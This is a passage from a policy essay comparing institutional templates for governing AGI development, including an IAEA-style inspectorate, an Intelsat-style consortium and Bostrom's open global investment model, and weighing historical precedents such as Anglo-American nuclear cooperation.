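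Gomes still wants a body like the IAEA, but would have chips confirm what they are running and limit the computing power available for unconfirmed work. Software safeguards and legal liability would cover some of what these controls miss, but older chips without these features would remain a gap. Belfield accepts that monitoring would be less useful if better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

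One objection to the IAEA as a template is that it deals with governments, while private companies train the most advanced AI models. This objection is fairly weak against Belfield's design, because national regulators would deal with the companies and the agency would check the regulators. Only five to ten companies would need close attention.

**The IAEA's enforcement has been patchy.** It failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and later gained wider inspection rights partly as a result. It caught North Korea breaking its commitments in the early 1990s, but could not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006. An AI agency could have a stronger sanction in cutting off chip imports, since a country without them would struggle to train frontier models. That threat would matter much less to the US, which designs most of the chips and could block exports itself,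 or to China if its own chips became good enough.

European leaders have moved closer to the idea. In September 2026, more than 30 countries proposed exploring an international body for AI. That same month, von der Leyen called for slowing down, or "pacing", frontier AI (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Someone would need to check that developers kept to any agreed pace.

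Belfield would combine the agency with a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies to build frontier AI. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. An Intelsat for AGI could also work alongside an inspectorate, and MacAskill's version would probably need one to enforce its ban on large training runs elsewhere.

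### Open global investment

Bostrom's OGI model is the closest to how companies already develop AI. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation and sell shares as widely as possible. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival countries, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom presents the model as an option worth comparing with the others and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

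Different classes of share could have different voting rights. In Bostrom's example, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the company might reserve the others for its founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The numbers are only illustrative, but they would let the holders of a small fraction of the shares control the company. If class C made up 1% of the shares and class A the rest, class C would have about 91% of the votes.

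The host government, probably the US, could still block dangerous products or halt development. In exchange, it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could put data centres in several countries. It could also give cryptographic keys to several foreign governments, so that the American data centres would stop if too many of those governments withheld approval.

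Bostrom compares this directly with an Intelsat for AGI and sees several advantages:

- Private shareholders would help defend the project. Wealthy and influential people who had invested in it would lose money if the US seized it, so they would oppose a seizure. Multinationals use the same tactic when they bring in prominent local families as partners in risky countries.
- Company law already exists, so nobody would have to wait for a treaty. It may also protect investors better. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.
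- Governments would not have to pay, because private investors, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could supply the money.
- AI companies would probably prefer running their own projects to working as contractors for an intergovernmental body.

Bostrom also sees reasons to prefer the Intelsat model. Countries outside the US might find a project run by governments more legitimate than a foreign company. They might also get better tax terms. A company pays most of its tax where it is incorporated, but members of an international organization could more easily negotiate an exemption from US tax. China might be more willing to close its own projects in favor of a joint one than in favor of an American company, though Bostrom considers either unlikely at present.

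The argument about seizure is weaker than the one about funding. Bostrom admits that an AGI company could be a more tempting target than a defence contractor, because it would employ few people, might be blamed for mass unemployment and could make enormous profits. If the US seized the company, legal protection might get shareholders compensated, but they would still lose their say over AGI. Even without a seizure, the US could refuse to export the technology. Foreign shareholders would still receive profits and votes but might not be able to use what the company had built.

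Bostrom compares the fairness of OGI and a US government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so OGI looks slightly more equal. But this comparison probably understates inequality under OGI, because founders, employees and early investors own a larger share of the leading AI companies than of the stock market as a whole.

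One reader objected online that OGI would give a huge windfall to these same people, who in the reader's view had made the world more dangerous by speeding up AI. Bostrom replied that society should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. He suggested that governments could instead tax very large gains more heavily, perhaps adding ten percentage points above a trillion dollars, as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscation.

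Regulators might also be too slow if AI began to improve very quickly. Bostrom suggests that the company could meet regularly with senior officials or have government representatives on the inside. But if officials became deeply involved, investors would need stronger assurances that the government was not gradually taking over the company.

### The five templates compared

In the table, speed means how soon a project or agency could begin work, and security means how well it could keep dangerous technology from spreading. Both ratings are rough judgments about AGI, not records of how the original institutions performed.

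| Template | Owner | Funding | Control | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | US taxpayers | US officials | Fast, if Congress pays | Potentially the strongest |
| CERN | Member governments | Mostly governments | Member governments | Slow | Difficult with staff from many countries |
| IAEA | Member governments own the agency, not the AI | Member governments | Agency inspects; governments enforce | Gradual, perhaps decades | Good for large training runs, poor for copied models |
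| Intelsat | Member governments and investors | Members' capital and sales of equity | Weighted votes, with a US majority | Slower than a company; interim terms help | Depends on who joins and what they share |
| Open global investment | Private and state shareholders | Mostly private investors | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Fastest, since the companies exist | Company security, with government help |

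## What a past institution can show about AGI

Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a joint project to build a commercially and strategically important technology. Whether one satellite consortium can support that claim depends on what historical comparisons are useful for. AI researchers have debated that question mostly in connection with nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

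*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, including Cold War strategy. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. A short article rejecting the comparison outright would probably not have qualified, so the review is a better guide to how people use the comparison than to whether it is sound.

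The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that many of the comparisons do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being much alike.

Some authors borrow concepts from history, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no power seeks dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Others look to history for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946. The US offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international agency, and the Soviet Union refused, in one reading because the plan seemed designed to cement American dominance. History can also make a bold proposal, such as giving up national control of AI, harder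 to dismiss as naive, because governments seriously discussed doing the same with atomic energy in the 1940s.

Critics think nuclear weapons and AI are too different for the comparison to be useful. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, and people disagree more about AI's danger than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

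That is a better defence of studying nuclear history than of copying an institution, because a rule that worked in one setting usually needs similar conditions to work in another. Forethought offers Intelsat as a neglected option, which requires little similarity between the two cases, but it also draws on Intelsat for advice about votes, membership and interim terms, which requires much more.

Some of the researchers in Hatz's review acknowledge further limits. Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution about relying on a single case and about possible bias in the historical record. Accounts of Intelsat are also biased because they rely heavily on American government papers and former staff's recollections.

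Policymakers can also pick the wrong comparison. In *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, Khong (1992) argues that leaders use analogies to think through decisions as well as to justify them, so a poor analogy can change policy. Hornstein (2021), drawing on Khong in *Afghanistanization*, explains that officials tend to pick a case that resembles their own on the surface or comes easily to mind. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* goes further and treats the flaw as intrinsic to reasoning by analogy, whether someone is choosing where to take a date or whether to invade Iraq.

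Intelsat is less well known than the Manhattan Project, so people are less likely to choose it as a precedent just because it comes easily to mind. The greater risk is that they choose it for surface similarities. Satellites and AGI are both commercial, strategic and American-led, but the 1964 deal also depended on a large American lead and on partners that had no technology of their own.

### What one case can support

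A precedent might support the claim that something is possible, that it is likely, or that a particular rule made it succeed. A single case is enough to support only the first claim. Intelsat shows that a leading country can be willing to share a strategic technology it could have built alone, but it doesn't show whether a country would share one with the military value of AGI.

To say that such a project is likely to succeed, a researcher would need to know how many others failed. Even if only one in twenty succeeded, a researcher who picked one at random would have a 5% chance of picking a success, and one who searched for a success would always find one.

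Showing that a rule caused the result is harder still. The 1964 talks had few participants, interim terms, weighted votes, an American side in a hurry and a weak European one. Researchers cannot separate these influences by looking only at the outcome, but documents can help. The American position paper of February 1964 shows that officials expected to trade later influence for early control, which is fairly good evidence that interim terms helped to produce the deal. The evidence that the supermajority rule had an effect is weaker, because the committee usually agreed unanimously. Members may have compromised because they knew a vote would need wide support, or they may have agreed anyway.

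A second case is most useful when it resembles the first but has a different rule. The League of Nations and the United Nations come close to such a pair, and van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* examines how the UN came about. The Senate kept the United States out of the League, and Congress later made clear that it required a veto in the UN. Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that some veto for the great powers was close to inevitable, but that France's permanent seat was not, and came from Churchill's wish for another European power to balance American influence.

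Even comparing these two organizations cannot isolate the effect of the veto, because a world war came between them, and Roosevelt and Truman brought senior Republicans into the planning to avoid repeating Woodrow Wilson's defeat. The note is also preliminary, based on 20 hours of research.

### Choosing a case that succeeded

MacAskill and Hadshar looked for a mainly commercial precedent, which is a sensible way to find a design, but their essay does not compare Intelsat with similar projects that failed. One possible comparison is the European Launcher Development Organisation, which several governments formed in the early 1960s to build a rocket and which never put a satellite into orbit.

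Hadshar's survey of voting rules, written for Forethought, is broader and covers 18 bodies. But Hadshar chose them "pragmatically", because they seemed relevant, so the survey cannot provide a success rate either. It is useful because some of its cases complicate the lesson about weighted voting.

The International Seabed Authority regulates deep-sea mining. Its members have equal votes, but important Council decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and majority support within each of four groups, including the largest investors and the developing countries. Hadshar writes that the US wanted weighted voting and refused to join, which would support the Intelsat model. This account is probably too simple, because the US signed the 1994 agreement that revised the Authority's rules, although the Senate has never approved the underlying treaty.

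The fusion project ITER weights its votes. Europe has 45.6%, while the US, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have 9.1% each. Decisions on the budget, new members and amendments require unanimity. So the US has joined a technology project in which it holds less than a tenth of the votes and two of its rivals are members. It probably found this easier to accept because commercial fusion was still far off.

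To find out whether Intelsat is typical, someone would have to list comparable projects before checking how they turned out, and include the ones that collapsed during negotiations. The dataset of roughly 300 postwar organizations that Hadshar cites could be a starting point, though it would miss projects that never reached a treaty.

### Early success and later decline

Forethought says it concentrates on Intelsat's early history. Those years went well by the founders' standards. The United States later lost control of Intelsat, which also lost market share. Such a project is still possible, but those losses matter to a government deciding whether to join one.

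An American official might notice that the US lost its majority in Intelsat less than nine years after signing. An ally would find this one of the most encouraging parts of Intelsat's history, because the US kept its promise to renegotiate.

The early years could matter even more for AGI than they did for satellites. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the interim terms could still apply when AGI arrived, so the US would probably have its majority at the most important moment. European countries had more to bargain with by 1971 than in 1964, but if AGI gave the project's leading member a growing advantage, its allies might have less to bargain with by the time they renegotiated.

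The UN Charter is a discouraging precedent. UN members were due to hold a conference in 1955 to consider changes to it, but the conference never took place. They have amended the Charter only five times, each time to accommodate a larger membership.

Records of the 1969–71 Intelsat negotiations could help show whether the US gave ground because the treaty required a new agreement or because its partners had grown stronger. If it was mostly because its partners had grown stronger, a promise to renegotiate would do little for allies who were falling behind. Whether allies would fall behind depends on how fast others can catch up once AI does most AI research, and evidence on that is only beginning to appear.

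### The American motive

Kennedy's desire for prestige does not fully explain Intelsat, since the Moon landing also promised prestige but remained a national project. Sharing was part of the appeal of satellites because the US hoped to win over the countries that would use them. Reaching AGI first could bring prestige without any partners, as the Moon landing did.

Some of the practical benefits that Forethought expects do not require partners. The US can hire foreign researchers and buy chips without giving other countries a vote. It would also give up more by sharing AGI than it did by sharing satellites. Competition with China could motivate the US as strongly as the Cold War did, but it might lead to more secrecy instead of an alliance.

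A crisis could change the calculation. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a time when the shock of the atomic bomb made extreme proposals seem reasonable. That openness did not last, and it did not lead to international control of atomic weapons.

Other conditions have changed as well.

| | Satellites in 1964 | AGI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | The Soviet Union launched a rival network seven years later | The best Chinese open models are some months behind |
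| Control of the technology | The government owned the rockets and paid for much of the research | Private companies build the leading models and own most of the chips |
| Congress | Had already passed a law calling for a global system with other countries | Is considering proposals to regulate AI companies |
| Allies' position | No comparable technology | Essential suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines |

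A lead of months gives the US a reason to pool resources with its allies, but leaves little time to negotiate. It also makes excluding China riskier than excluding the Soviet Union was. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China could easily make this objection to a project in which the US held 52% of the equity, and it is much better placed to build an alternative than the Soviet Union was in 1964.

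*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) lists three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These measures could give the government some of the expertise it would need for a joint project. But they would leave development with private companies, an arrangement closer to Bostrom's open global investment than to Intelsat.

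The clearest evidence of a strong enough motive would be a president asking Congress to pay for a joint project, or offering allies votes in one. General statements about working with allies would be much weaker evidence.

### Whether the US would keep its word

Britain has already experienced something like what allies in an AGI project would fear. It was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb, in September 1941, and showed little interest when Roosevelt proposed a joint project because it believed its scientists were ahead. Within about a year, the American programme had overtaken Britain's. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the minister in charge of the British work warned that the country's early research was "a dwindling asset".

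Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and each promised not to use it against an enemy without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Hyde Park in New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the Hyde Park agreement, and Brown calls it "a dead letter".

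The promises began to fail soon after the war. In November 1945, President Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help building a plutonium plant, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science (Arneson, State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). In August 1946, he signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted nuclear information, even civilian information, punishable by death.

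Secrecy was part of the problem. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill told the House of Commons that he had shown it to McMahon in January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). In February 1952, The Spectator (1952) reported McMahon's regret that the Act's drafters had not known all the facts.

But Congress's ignorance does not explain what happened after it found out. Britain was receiving half of the available uranium ore while the American programme ran short. In January 1948, a new arrangement gave the US most of the ore and ended Britain's right of consent over the bomb. In return, the US agreed to exchange information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that the exchanges were more restricted in practice than Britain wanted. British spy scandals then made Washington more wary. Britain tested its own bomb in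 1952, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958.

Bostrom cites this history to argue for private property rights rather than agreements between governments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to treaties, because the wartime promises were secret and the Senate never voted on them. Bostrom accepts that ratified treaties are safer, but adds that the US broke those too. In the 1870s it seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

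That example also poses a problem for Bostrom's own model. The court treated the seizure as a taking of property and ordered compensation, as a court might for foreign shareholders in an AGI company, but the US kept the land.

Intelsat is evidence that the US might keep its promises to partners in an AGI project, since it honoured its promise to renegotiate. But the Intelsat agreement was public, and the US still needed its partners to use the system. The atomic case is closer to AGI in military importance, and in that case the US ended full cooperation only once the technology worked.

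MacAskill designed his kill switches and divided model weights for this danger. Unlike property rights, they would not depend on an American court. Bostrom would add similar switches to his model, so the two disagree more about who should own AGI than about the need for physical safeguards. But the British case suggests two weaknesses. Allies might bargain a safeguard away, as Britain did with its right of consent. A switch could also stop the US from using the shared data centres, but it would not give the allies an AGI of their own.

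Engineers could test part of this now by running a large model across several countries and challenging the host government to copy its weights. The US could also run a small political test by letting allies hold a working kill switch over one important American data centre, which would be better evidence of its intentions than another written promise.
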